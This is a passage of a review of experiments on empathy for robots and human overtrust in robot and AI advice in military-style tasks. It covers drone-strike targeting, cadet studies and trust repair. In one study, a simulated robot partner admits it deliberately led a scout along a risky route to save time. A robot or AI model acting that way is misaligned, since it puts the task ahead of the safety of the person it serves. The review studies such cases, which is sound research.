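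Participants' tendency to attribute human qualities to technology was a better predictor of empathy. They answered five questions to measure this tendency, such as how far an average robot has consciousness. Those who scored higher also reported more empathy for the robot they had worked with. The tendency accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in empathy scores, and 14 per cent on the six questions. An army worried about soldiers holding back might therefore need to consider who operates a robot as well as what it looks like. But Schömbs and her co-authors found this link in an exploratory analysis of self-reports, and they did not test whether the same tendency predicted who signed the petition.

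Participants only had to click a button and tick a box to sign it. When the researchers asked for reasons, one participant said that it "costs me nothing" to do something good for the robot. The choice is therefore poor evidence about whether people would hold back from sacrificing a robot when sparing it would take up someone's time or make them less safe.

*Feeling with a robot* describes an experiment in which participants donated more money to repair a robot after reading a technical description of it than after reading a humanising one. The researchers suspected that the humanising text had hidden the practical need for the repair. When they explained that need in a second experiment, the difference slightly reversed. This suggests that a personal story about a military robot could sometimes distract people from the robot's usefulness and make them less careful with it.

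In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (2024), a malfunctioning robot repeatedly asked people for help. Those who had heard a sad story took longer before they first gave up on it. But some people who had given up came back, and once the researchers counted them, the story no longer made a significant difference. It did not raise self-reported empathy either. Recording only the first refusal would have made the story's effect look stronger, which supports Wen's case for watching behaviour over time.

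More recent evidence more strongly supports the idea that a human shape matters. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants watched videos of people abusing robots. The more humanlike the robot, the more strongly participants tended to empathise with it and condemn the abusers. Many saw a humanoid as a defenceless victim of bullying, and a four-legged Unitree robot drew the sort of pity people feel for an animal. Participants often began by assessing the technical abilities of a six-legged "spider", and those who felt sorry for it seemed to think they had to justify the feeling. But the abuse in the videos served no purpose, and someone who condemns it might still approve of sending the same robot into a minefield.

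Attachment can also have benefits. Sangseok You and colleagues studied 114 people in 57 teams, each with two people and two robots. People performed better with robots they felt a strong emotional attachment to, according to the University of Michigan's *Humans and robots*. Sangseok You concluded that companies such as Amazon should encourage this attachment among their workers. However, warehouse workers rarely have to decide whether to sacrifice a robot they are fond of.

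### From the laboratory to a soldier under fire

None of these experimenters reports observing soldiers in danger. *Saving Private Robot* (Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval, 2022) said that the psychology of working with robots on the battlefield had not yet been systematically studied. The laboratory results may still apply to soldiers, but how far depends on what each experimenter measured.

Hypothetical choices, such as Nijssen's dilemma, show what people judge to be right or believe they would do. Soldiers make such judgements when they plan a mission or write a procedure for using robots, and a commander who came to think of a robot as able to feel might keep it in reserve too long. Under fire, soldiers have less time to think, and they have more reason to act because their comrades are at risk. The bomb technicians Carpenter interviewed answered a similar question by putting the human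 first.

A delay of a few seconds may reveal a reaction that people would not admit to or do not notice. Darling's participants waited two to four seconds longer if they had read a story about a motionless toy or scored high on compassion. A delay that short could matter a great deal to a squad that needs the robot to block a doorway at once, but it hardly matters to an operator who needs ten minutes to drive a robot up to a suspicious parcel.

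But Darling's participants may also have hesitated because a stranger had asked them to smash a harmless toy with a mallet for no good reason. An operator who sends a robot towards a bomb knows why he is doing it, does not strike the robot himself and usually hopes to get it back. Each of these differences should shorten the hesitation.

Wen's simulation comes closest to the military decision, because participants had a job to do and could spare the robot only by doing more of the work themselves. It may overstate people's reluctance to sacrifice a robot, since participants risked no injury. It may also understate that reluctance, since the robot was only simulated. In *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, a robot played Sudoku with each participant, then developed a computer virus and said it was afraid that a repair would erase its memory. When a researcher came in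 and reset it, people felt more for a physical robot than for a simulated one. A soldier who has carried a real robot, cleaned it and slept beside it might feel even more for it.

Orders could weaken the influence of a story about a robot. In another experiment reviewed in *Feeling with a robot*, researchers introduced a robot to children as either a friend or a machine, then interrupted their game and asked them to put it away. The introduction made no clear difference, and several children explained that adults were allowed to put a robot away. Soldiers are trained adults, but they too act under an authority that can make the decision for them. An operator directly ordered to send the robot is less free to spare it than one who may choose when and how to send it.

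Experience with robots may make people less inclined to see them as human, but whether it also makes people more willing to lose them is less certain. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, people who were more familiar with robots agreed more often to help a malfunctioning robot. They may have felt more for it, or just been more patient with a machine that kept breaking down.

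## Experiments on following a robot's advice to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a robot adviser and asked them whether to fire missiles at buildings. The robot's advice was worthless because a fixed schedule determined whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant, regardless of the right answer. The participants did not know this.

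### The drone task

Participants first watched a slideshow about a drone that would fly itself to 12 destinations, some occupied by violent enemies, such as members of ISIS, and the others by civilian allies. The slides showed civilians, including children, and the devastation after a drone strike. Participants learned that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire at anyone was not a safe choice. The robot then told them that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs. On a practice trial, it agreed with them.

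Each of the 12 trials had the same steps:

1. Eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four a tilde (~), which meant allies.
2. One of the photographs came back without its symbol and stayed on the screen. The participant said whether it had shown enemies or allies, and rated his or her confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed. It did each on half of the trials.
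4. The participant answered the same question again, and rated his or her confidence again.
5. The robot commented on the second answer, and the participant fired a missile or withdrew.

The researchers did not tell participants whether their answers were right. They had used pilot tests to adjust the difficulty so that people would feel neither certain nor completely unsure, and average confidence in a first answer was about 55.

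Experiment 1 had 135 participants, all undergraduates who took part for course credit. More than three quarters were women, and the average age was 21. The adviser for 66 of them was RoboThespian, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall with moving arms, hands and facial expressions. It stood two metres from their table. The other 69 saw a projection of the same robot at the same height. In both versions, the robot turned towards the photographs as if looking at them, gestured, and varied its wording to sound less mechanical.

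Participants kept their first answer in 98.8 per cent of cases when the robot agreed and reversed it in 58.3 per cent when the robot disagreed. They went against their first answer slightly more often in their missile decisions (61.9 per cent of disagreements), perhaps because the robot had commented a second time by then.

The robot's physical presence made no significant difference to either decision, although participants rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent and more alive. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, combined the results of 34 studies and also found no significant difference between physical and virtual robots in how humanlike and socially present they seemed or how much they engaged people. The results varied a good deal between studies, so physical presence may still matter for some tasks.

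These are percentages of decisions, not of people. UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), says that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds, but the same figures could arise if nearly everyone changed their minds on some trials but not others.

### What the advice cost

Participants' first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials. After the robot disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their second answers were right. A short calculation shows how this happened. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of right answers that people abandon when the robot disagrees, and *w* the share of wrong answers that they abandon. Then:

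final accuracy after a disagreement = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

The first term is the right answers that participants kept, and the second is the wrong answers that they corrected. The overall rate of reversal is *ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*. Putting the published figures into both equations gives a *c* of about 53 per cent and a *w* of about 72 per cent. In every 100 disagreements, participants began with 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones. They abandoned 38 of the right answers and corrected 20 of the wrong ones, which left them with 54 right answers.

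People changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they apparently had some sense of when their memory was good. But they changed more than half of their right answers when the robot disagreed, even though its advice wasn't based on any information about the right answer.

Accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent only on the trials where the robot disagreed. It hardly changed when the robot agreed, so participants' final accuracy over all 12 targets would have been about 63 per cent.

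Participants' willingness to switch would have improved their accuracy if the robot had been right more often. If they had switched at the same rates, but the robot had been right in a share *r* of trials, independently of their own mistakes, they would have gained (1 − *a*)*wr* in accuracy and lost *ac*(1 − *r*). The gain exceeds the loss when *r* is above about 66 per cent. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have raised their accuracy from 72 to about 86 per cent.

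### Whether it was unreasonable to switch

Participants overtrusted the robot, but they had almost no way to find out how well it performed. If two advisers disagree and their mistakes are independent, it makes sense to side with the more accurate one. Participants seem to have thought the robot was more accurate than they were. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85.

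Participants also could not infer much about the robot's accuracy from how often it disagreed with them. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should expect an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time to disagree on about four of the 12 trials, and the robot disagreed on six. But a participant who thought he was only guessing would have expected six disagreements however accurate the robot was.

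Participants mostly deferred to the robot when they were unsure. In Experiment 1, those who reversed an answer had an average initial confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. After siding with the robot, their confidence averaged 48, so they fired or withdrew on its advice without being more certain than before.

They may also have gone along with the robot out of politeness, or because they saw it as an authority. Holbrook and colleagues think belief in its competence was at least part of the reason, because participants who rated it as more intelligent also switched more often. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and someone who has just launched missiles on a robot's advice has a motive to call it intelligent. The second experiment provides better evidence against politeness, because one of its robots did not speak during the trials.

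### A human body, a voice and a text box

For Experiment 2, the team recruited 423 American adults online and paid them $4.50 each. Their average age was 42. Each worked with one of three virtual robots. The last column of the table gives the average score, out of five, on the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale.

| Robot | How it advised | Answers reversed after it disagreed | Anthropomorphism score |
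|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Humanoid | The projected robot from Experiment 1, which spoke, gestured and reacted to each choice | 67.9% | 2.61 |
| Interactive Nonhumanoid | A machine with cameras, which spoke in the same voice and reacted in the same way | 68.9% | 2.54 |
| Nonhumanoid | The same machine, which explained the task aloud but then gave its verdicts in a text box | 65.1% | 2.30 |

People gave way slightly more often to the talking machine than to the humanoid, so a humanlike body added nothing. They gave way to these two talking robots three or four percentage points more often than to the machine with a text box. The talking robots had a voice, responded to what the participant had just done and argued when the participant held out, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The main result is that even the machine with a text box got participants to change nearly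 two-thirds of the answers it disputed, and all three differences between the machines are small by comparison.

Even the small effect of talking is uncertain. Holbrook and colleagues compared how often people reversed their answers after the robot disagreed and after it agreed. The gap was significantly wider for both talking robots than for the text box, but part of it comes from trials on which the robot agreed and almost nobody changed an answer. When the robot disagreed, people did not reverse their identifications significantly more often with the talking robots than with the text box, at least on the only reading of the regression table that reproduces the percentages above. If talking had no effect, differences of that size would arise by chance about a quarter to a third of the time. The differences in missile decisions after disagreement only just reached significance.

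Participants saw the three robots as almost equally humanlike, with all three scoring below the middle of the scale (last column), although the robots looked and behaved very differently. The experiment therefore compared designs well, but it could not show what happens when people see one robot as much more humanlike than another. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people attribute human qualities to almost any agent unless they make an effort not to, and that a demanding task leaves them less capacity for that effort.

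The robot's design also affected people's confidence. Participants who kept their initial decision lost about 11 points of confidence when the humanoid disagreed, and 7 when the text box did. Those who reversed their decision became almost 7 points more confident if the text box had disagreed, but fewer than 3 points more confident if the humanoid had. Perhaps a short written verdict seems more like a measurement than a spoken opinion does. If so, a plain display could make an operator more confident in a wrong decision than a talking robot would.

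The accuracy figures for Experiment 2 are inconsistent. The paper reports 65.0 per cent for first answers, 67.3 per cent for reversals after disagreement and 41.3 per cent for final accuracy after disagreement. In the same equations, these figures give a *c* of about 70 per cent and a *w* of about 62 per cent, which would mean people abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. The paper's text and its regression both indicate the opposite. If the text and the first two figures are correct, final accuracy must have been above 45 per cent, and the regression implies about 52 per cent. The reversal rates do not depend on the reported fall of 23.7 points in accuracy, but that fall is unreliable until someone recalculates it from the team's public data.

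### Hesitation before killing

In both experiments, participants who had first called a target an ally were less likely to change their minds than those who had called it an enemy. This is the only direct sign in the experiments that people hesitated to kill.

This reluctance was stronger when participants decided whether to fire the missile. In Experiment 2, the odds that participants stuck to their first identification were about 1.6 times as high after "ally" as after "enemy". For the missile decision, the ratio was about 2.3. If participants called roughly half of the targets allies, then when the robot disagreed, they spared about 75 per cent of their supposed enemies but still fired on about 57 per cent of their supposed allies. So the robot could talk people out of a strike more easily than into one.

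Holbrook and colleagues infer that people making real decisions may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to refrain from it. That resistance would protect civilians from some of a robot's mistakes, but not a squad whose robot mistook an approaching enemy for a friend. The main analyses also do not test whether the humanoid weakened people's reluctance to kill more than the text box did, which designers of humanlike military robots would want to know.

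### How West Point cadets compared with civilians

Holbrook's participants were students and members of the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on future officers, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. On most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a 2022 survey across nine countries. The experiment did not involve a robot or a decision to fire.

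On the easier aircraft, civilians switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of the trials with an AI adviser, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. These figures are much lower than Holbrook's partly because they include trials on which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues used a model to estimate the rates for wrong advice alone, which were 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets. Even these rates include people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice, so they could not switch to it. In practice rounds, civilians had been right 52 per cent of the time and cadets 77 per cent. If their first answers on the easier aircraft were right as often, wrong advice overturned about 35 per cent of the civilians' right answers and 11 per cent of the cadets', compared with 53 per cent for Holbrook's students.

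The task probably explains part of this gap. The cadets and civilians could compare each aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's students had to remember a photograph they had seen for less than a second. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment with no lives at stake, in which the rates fell between those of the cadets and the students. People who had first chosen correctly switched to the AI's wrong answer in 32 per cent of cases if they had experience with AI, and in 40 per cent if they did not.

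The cadets also seem to have judged advisers by how well tested they were, as they should. They switched almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one still in testing (8.5 and 4.6 per cent), and about equally often for an AI system and a human. The civilians hardly distinguished between the advisers. Holbrook's experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people defer more to a robot than to a person. The small difference between AI and human advisers in both of Kahn's groups suggests that much of the deference may be to advice in general.

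Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they did not test this. The cadets started out better at recognising aircraft, and they took part three years after the civilians. Their judgement was still better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but other differences between the groups could explain this.

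Rejecting a machine's advice can also be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. They also report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high as a measure of distrust. It is based on a number of trials equal to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer and sensibly kept it.

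### Humanlike design and trust among civilians

Wider research on civilians mostly finds that humanlike features increase trust, but findings differ on how much. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation. A humanlike voice had a stronger effect in organisational settings, while appearance and personality had stronger effects outside them. That fits Holbrook's result, in which a talking machine did as well as a humanoid. But Zhou and colleagues also found stronger effects when people dealt with an agent remotely or when it had no physical body, and the effect in Experiment 2 was small even though both conditions applied.

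Klein (2025) estimated a smaller effect for text chatbots in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*. Across 142 papers and 41,642 participants, making a chatbot more humanlike had a small effect on people's responses to it. These responses included attitudes and rapport as well as trust.

Individual experiments show why the totals vary. Schreiter, Morillo-Mendez and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction*, had 33 people walk past an automated forklift in a corridor two metres wide. For 19 of them, a small humanoid robot sat on top like a driver and turned its head to follow them. These 19 reported more trust than the others, averaging 59.7 compared with 52.5, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Schreiter and colleagues mention two earlier experiments with industrial robot arms in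 which humanlike features made no difference to trust. They suspect that people judge a robot more by its performance when they have to handle objects with it. In an online survey of 74 people, Pinney, Carroll and Newbury (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, found that a robot seemed less trustworthy with a human face than with a cartoon one.

The forklift experiment and the survey asked people how much they trusted a robot, while Holbrook recorded what people did when a robot contradicted them. A friendly face could raise trust ratings without changing many decisions, particularly if people already defer to a plain machine two-thirds of the time.

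Holbrook and colleagues propose instead that people trust a robot whose features seem to suit the job. A machine with cameras looks well equipped to classify photographs, with or without arms and a face. A robot that can make eye contact may seem better qualified to judge a stranger's intentions or to negotiate. On this view, a humanoid might have more influence over whether a soldier fires on a man at a checkpoint than over whether a drone operator strikes a building.

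### Following a robot in an emergency

Holbrook's research on emergencies supports the idea that the effect of a robot's body depends on the task. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual reality simulation in which a robot shows the participant around a university building and makes two obvious navigation errors. A gunman then attacks. The robot recommends hiding when there are exits nearby, and finally leads the way towards a distant exit close to the gunman. It is humanoid for some participants and more machinelike for others. For a third group, the robot switches itself off, so that the researchers can see what people do without advice.

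According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, an article about the laboratory, people in its emergency simulations were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. In one study, more than half delayed their escape because the robot told them to stay. Holbrook now recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some contexts. The article does not give the size of the difference, and the finding conflicts with Nijssen's report that adults distrusted a humanlike robot when their own lives needed saving. If people do follow humanoids more, one reason may be that a robot with a human body looks suited to leading someone out of a building.

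Real danger may make people more obedient to a robot. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers filled a building with smoke and set off a fire alarm. People followed a guide robot even after they had seen it fail, and even when they noticed that it was going the wrong way. In virtual versions without direct threat, people had not followed a faulty robot. Soldiers under fire may therefore be no more sceptical of a robot than students in a laboratory.

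Soldiers would usually learn more about a robot's record than Holbrook's participants did, but this would not necessarily make them more careful. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week holiday. Each day they chose between going on a safari and checking on the cat. As the robot kept working, their trust rose quickly and they checked less often. In the fourth week the robot failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner had gone on safari on those days. Operators of a targeting system that is right for months could similarly stop checking it.

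When people see a robot make a mistake, they may react more strongly if its design is humanlike. Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* describes 2026 research by Yigit Topoglu and colleagues, most of them at Drexel University. They found that people may see an expressive humanoid's error more as a breach of social rules than as a technical fault. Holbrook's research did not test this, because participants did not find out when the humanoid was wrong.

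Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. A drone operator can usually keep looking at the target, and works with other people under rules about when to fire. But the task may have made the robot easier to resist, because participants always gave their own answer first. If software labels a figure as an enemy before the operator has looked, the operator has no independent judgement to defend. To reduce overtrust, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. Such measures worked in an experiment on planning healthy meals. However, Holbrook's participants had already chosen an answer before they heard from the robot, and they still deferred to it in most disagreements.

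## Cadets and soldiers working with robots in training and trials

Researchers have seldom studied in the field how soldiers or cadets work with robots. A 2022 review of research on teams of people and autonomous machines excluded every military field study because none met its criteria. To help fill this gap, one team took Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to summer training at West Point and published its results in 2024.

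### A four-legged robot on exercise at West Point

The cadets practised a raid in an urban area and an attack from dense woods. They first saw a demonstration of the robot, Spot, and then the cadet acting as platoon sergeant decided which squad would have it. It could climb stairs, avoid collisions and usually get up after a fall, but it did not interpret the cadets' orders itself. An operator from the research team followed the squad, listened to what the cadets wanted and sent commands to the robot. For safety, the operator kept it six feet away from everyone.

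Fifty-five cadets filled in questionnaires after their exercise. Their average age was 21, nearly four in five were men, and two-thirds had no experience with military robots. They rated Spot on the five Godspeed scales and said how much they trusted it, from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each rating and trust, where 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relation.

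| Godspeed scale | Correlation with trust | Probability of a correlation this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 0.50 | less than 0.1% |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.36 | 0.7% |
| Perceived safety | 0.32 | 1.6% |
| Animacy | 0.12 | 39% |
| Anthropomorphism | −0.08 | 54% |

The researchers had expected all five ratings to correlate with trust, but cadets who saw Spot as more alive or more humanlike did not clearly trust it more or less than other cadets did. The researchers state in their summary that animacy correlated with trust, but the figures do not support this.

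Civilian research gives good reason to expect a link between anthropomorphism and trust. Zhou and colleagues found one, and so did a combined analysis of 78 studies that *Talking body* cites. The cadet study had only 55 participants, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.34 and 0.19, and a weak positive link remains possible. Cadets also rated Spot fairly low on anthropomorphism, and the researchers suspect that it wasn't humanlike enough for anthropomorphism to affect trust. If so, the result is weak evidence of how cadets would have reacted to a robot with a face and arms.

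The correlation of 0.50 also doesn't show that a more likeable robot would have won more trust, because every cadet worked with the same model. A cadet whose squad found Spot useful had a reason to both like and trust it. Cadets may also have credited the robot with some of the operator's intelligence, since the operator was the one who understood their orders.

Research on other AI systems supports this caution. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes a survey in which long-term users of virtual assistants who saw their assistant as more humanlike also had more faith in its integrity. But it also reports that several experiments that varied humanlike features found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions. People who already trust an assistant may come to see it as more human, which would produce the survey's correlation even if the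 design had no effect on trust.

The exercise let cadets choose whether to rely on the robot. They made their own plans, and some platoons left Spot on standby because they had no part for it. The published analysis covers only the questionnaires, so it does not show whether cadets who trusted Spot more gave it more to do. A platoon that left Spot on standby may have distrusted it, or may just have had no use for it in the woods.

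### Spot and a tracked robot in a reaction test

In a 2025 study, another team tried to avoid the limits of questionnaires by using an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from reaction times. The participants were 113 undergraduates with an average age of 19 and no military training, who took part for course credit.

The students saw photographs of Spot and of a tracked ground robot, both of which the US Army uses for reconnaissance, along with positive and negative words. They sorted each picture or word into a category as fast as they could. In some rounds, Spot shared a category with the positive words and the tracked robot with the negative ones, and in others the pairings were reversed. Someone who associates Spot with good things should sort faster when Spot is paired with positive words.

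On average, the students took 877 milliseconds to respond when Spot was paired with the positive words and 939 when the tracked robot was. This was a fairly small preference for Spot. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 63 per cent of the students leaned towards Spot and the rest towards the tracked robot.

Students' answers to two questionnaires about robots did not predict who preferred Spot. The researchers concluded that the test had detected attitudes that self-reports miss. However, the questions were about robots in general, such as whether the student would feel paranoid talking to one, and none was about which of the two robots the student preferred. A person who dislikes robots can still like Spot better than a tracked vehicle, and might have said so if asked.

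The preference may come from a general liking for dogs, as the researchers suggest, so it is not evidence that people prefer humanlike machines. The test also did not measure trust or reliance. A soldier who associates Spot with dogs could be happier to work with it but more reluctant to send it to a bomb.

### A robot's advice on whom to sacrifice

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell and colleagues (2025) studied what US Air Force Academy cadets did with an adviser's moral recommendations. The 62 cadets, whose average age was 19, worked with an adviser for three months during a course in military strategy. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them to a robot and 21 to a human. The robot was a Furhat, which has a realistic human face on a smooth white base. In a simulated command centre, both kinds of adviser helped cadets gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats.

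At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war and had to choose among five options for who would die. Option 1 sacrificed all the soldiers to save all the civilians, option 5 sacrificed all the civilians to save all the soldiers, and the other three were compromises. Option 5 resulted in the fewest total deaths. Cadets first answered without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they answered again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and they answered a third time.

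| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 41 | 21 |
| Changed their answer after the first advice | 20 (49%) | 10 (48%) |
| Of these, changed it again after the second advice | 18 | 10 |
| Median answer before advice | 2 | 2 |
| Median answer after the first advice | 3 | 3 |
| Median answer after the second advice | 2 | 1 |

About half of the cadets changed their answers whether the adviser was a robot or a human, and nearly all who did moved towards sacrificing more civilians, as the adviser had recommended. Kahn's West Point cadets had also taken an AI system's advice about as often as a human's. But Tossell's groups were small, so the robot could have been up to about 25 percentage points more or less persuasive than the human.

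Many cadets said they distrusted the robot's morals. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote, and another said it was useful for intelligence but not for advice. Cadets with a human adviser criticised the person instead. One called him an idiot, and another could not remember who the adviser was. Hardly anyone said they were just following advice, and those who changed their answers usually gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives. Yet the robot's advice led as large a share of cadets to change their answers as the human's did. Asking cadets whether they trust a robot's moral judgement may therefore reveal little about how much the robot influences them.

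Tossell and colleagues call the return towards protecting civilians a "moral rebound", in which cadets reassert their own values after going along with a machine. They also report that nearly half of the 30 cadets who first changed their answers ended up with a lasting change. The published counts allow a closer look at both claims:

- Sixteen of the 30 went back to exactly their original answer.
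- Thirteen ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start.
- One ended up protecting civilians less.
- Another six cadets, who had ignored the first advice, followed the second and also became more protective.

The advice to minimise total deaths left only one cadet more willing to sacrifice civilians than before. Most of the lasting change was towards the last advice cadets received. The 16 who returned to their first answer may have reasserted their values, but the adviser seems more likely to have persuaded the other 19 who became more protective.

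Every cadet received the two pieces of advice in the same order, and none answered repeatedly without advice. Some might have changed their minds anyway, but second thoughts alone would not have moved nearly everyone toward the advice. The experiment can't show whether the Furhat's humanlike design or the three months of work made it persuasive, because it didn't include a faceless robot or a group that had just met its adviser. The advice came in writing, so the robot's face and voice may have mattered less than they would in a spoken conversation.

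### Explaining an accident

A robot may lead a soldier into danger by mistake or because it accepted the risk to save time. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to each explanation. The Dutch Ministry of Defence supported the research, but the 44 participants were students aged 18 to 28, nearly all Dutch.

Each student played a scout in a simulation like a first-person shooter game. On two patrols, the scout searched for enemy troops in an area with hidden explosives, while a partner with a sensor led the way. The partner was a virtual four-legged robot for half of the students and a virtual human soldier for the other half. An experimenter controlled both. Students with the human partner met this experimenter beforehand, while those with the robot believed it was acting on its own.

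The partner first guided the scout safely around an explosive. Soon after its next instruction, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, which was meant to startle the student but did no harm. On one patrol, the partner then admitted giving the scout bad advice because its sensor was too weak. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

The students rated their partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity (whether it was honest and principled). The table combines the ratings for the robot and the human.

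| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Deliberate choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Deliberate choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Deliberate choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner admitted an error, its ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity all rose, and the last two almost fully recovered. When it said it had made a choice, only its ability rating recovered, and its benevolence rating fell further. Every student heard both explanations, in an order the researchers varied, so the difference came from what the partner said. How much an explanation helps compared with saying nothing is less certain, because the partner always gave one, and a few more minutes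 without an explosion might also have restored some trust.

Students rated the partner's ability higher after it admitted to a weak sensor than before, even though such a partner may well miss the next explosive too. Some of them blamed the sensor rather than the partner. That makes sense for a human soldier who carries a detector, but a robot's sensor is part of the robot. The drop in benevolence ratings after the deliberate choice was more reasonable, since the partner had knowingly put speed ahead of the scout's safety. Roff and Danks want soldiers to understand what an autonomous weapon prioritises, and an honest explanation of this kind could help them do so even if it lowers their trust.

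Kox and colleagues expected students to forgive a mistake more readily when a human made it than when a robot did, and to resent a deliberate choice more when it was a human's. They found no significant difference between the partners in either case. The simulation may have made them seem too alike. Students gave the human soldier an average of only 2.7 out of 5 for anthropomorphism, compared with 2.2 for the robot. The virtual humanoid that Holbrook and colleagues used to give random advice on targets had scored 2.6.

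These results all concern reported trust. The students were told to stay close to their partner, so the experiment did not test whether they would have stopped following it. When asked whether they would take the same partner on another mission, they gave similar answers after both explanations. Soldiers might judge the deliberate choice less harshly than the students did, since soldiers are used to commanders who accept some risk to finish a mission on time.

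### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a robot behaves badly in conversation. The US Air Force funded the research, and several of the researchers work at its academy, but the tasks were not military. Fifty young men each spent about two and a half hours at Drexel University with Pepper, the humanoid robot from Schömbs's puzzle experiment. A hidden operator controlled the robot.

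In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, half of the men met a Pepper robot that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and made sounds such as "uh-huh" while they spoke, and the other half met one that stayed still and gave no such cues. After a short chat, each man imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for a different one. The man then ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's opinion and could change his ranking. Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two rounds of this, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked the men to repeat themselves.

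The researchers measured reliance by how often a man changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. According to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, Pepper's influence score fell from 0.25 when it behaved well to 0.10 when it made mistakes. Reported trust also fell.

Published accounts disagree about whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in it declined faster and more dramatically, but Drexel University describes a sharp fall for both versions. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that mistakes damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded. The scientific paper's summary is more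 cautious than George Mason's announcement and says only that expressive design "can make robot errors disproportionately damaging to trust".

The accounts agree more closely about the link between trust and behaviour. Men who met the expressive Pepper took less of its advice if they reported less trust in it. Reported trust did not predict how much advice men took from the motionless one, although that robot's influence also fell. On this evidence, expressiveness made people's behaviour depend more on how they felt about the robot. However, the analysis was exploratory and each group had only about 25 men, so a link can easily appear in one group and not the other by chance.

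Sensors on the men's foreheads also showed more activity in two brain regions when the expressive Pepper made mistakes. One region helps people notice broken expectations, and the other helps them work out what someone intends. This activity is the researchers' main evidence that people take an expressive robot's mistakes as rudeness. Saliva tests also showed that men with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, trusted the expressive robot less after its mistakes. Topoglu and colleagues think the hormone made them more alert to bad behaviour. But they measured oxytocin and did not administer it, so it may not have caused the loss of trust.

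Because the mistakes always came in the third round of the main sessions, tiredness or boredom could explain some of the change. The researchers checked this with analyses that varied the order, and these gave small but consistent support for the pattern they had found with oxytocin.

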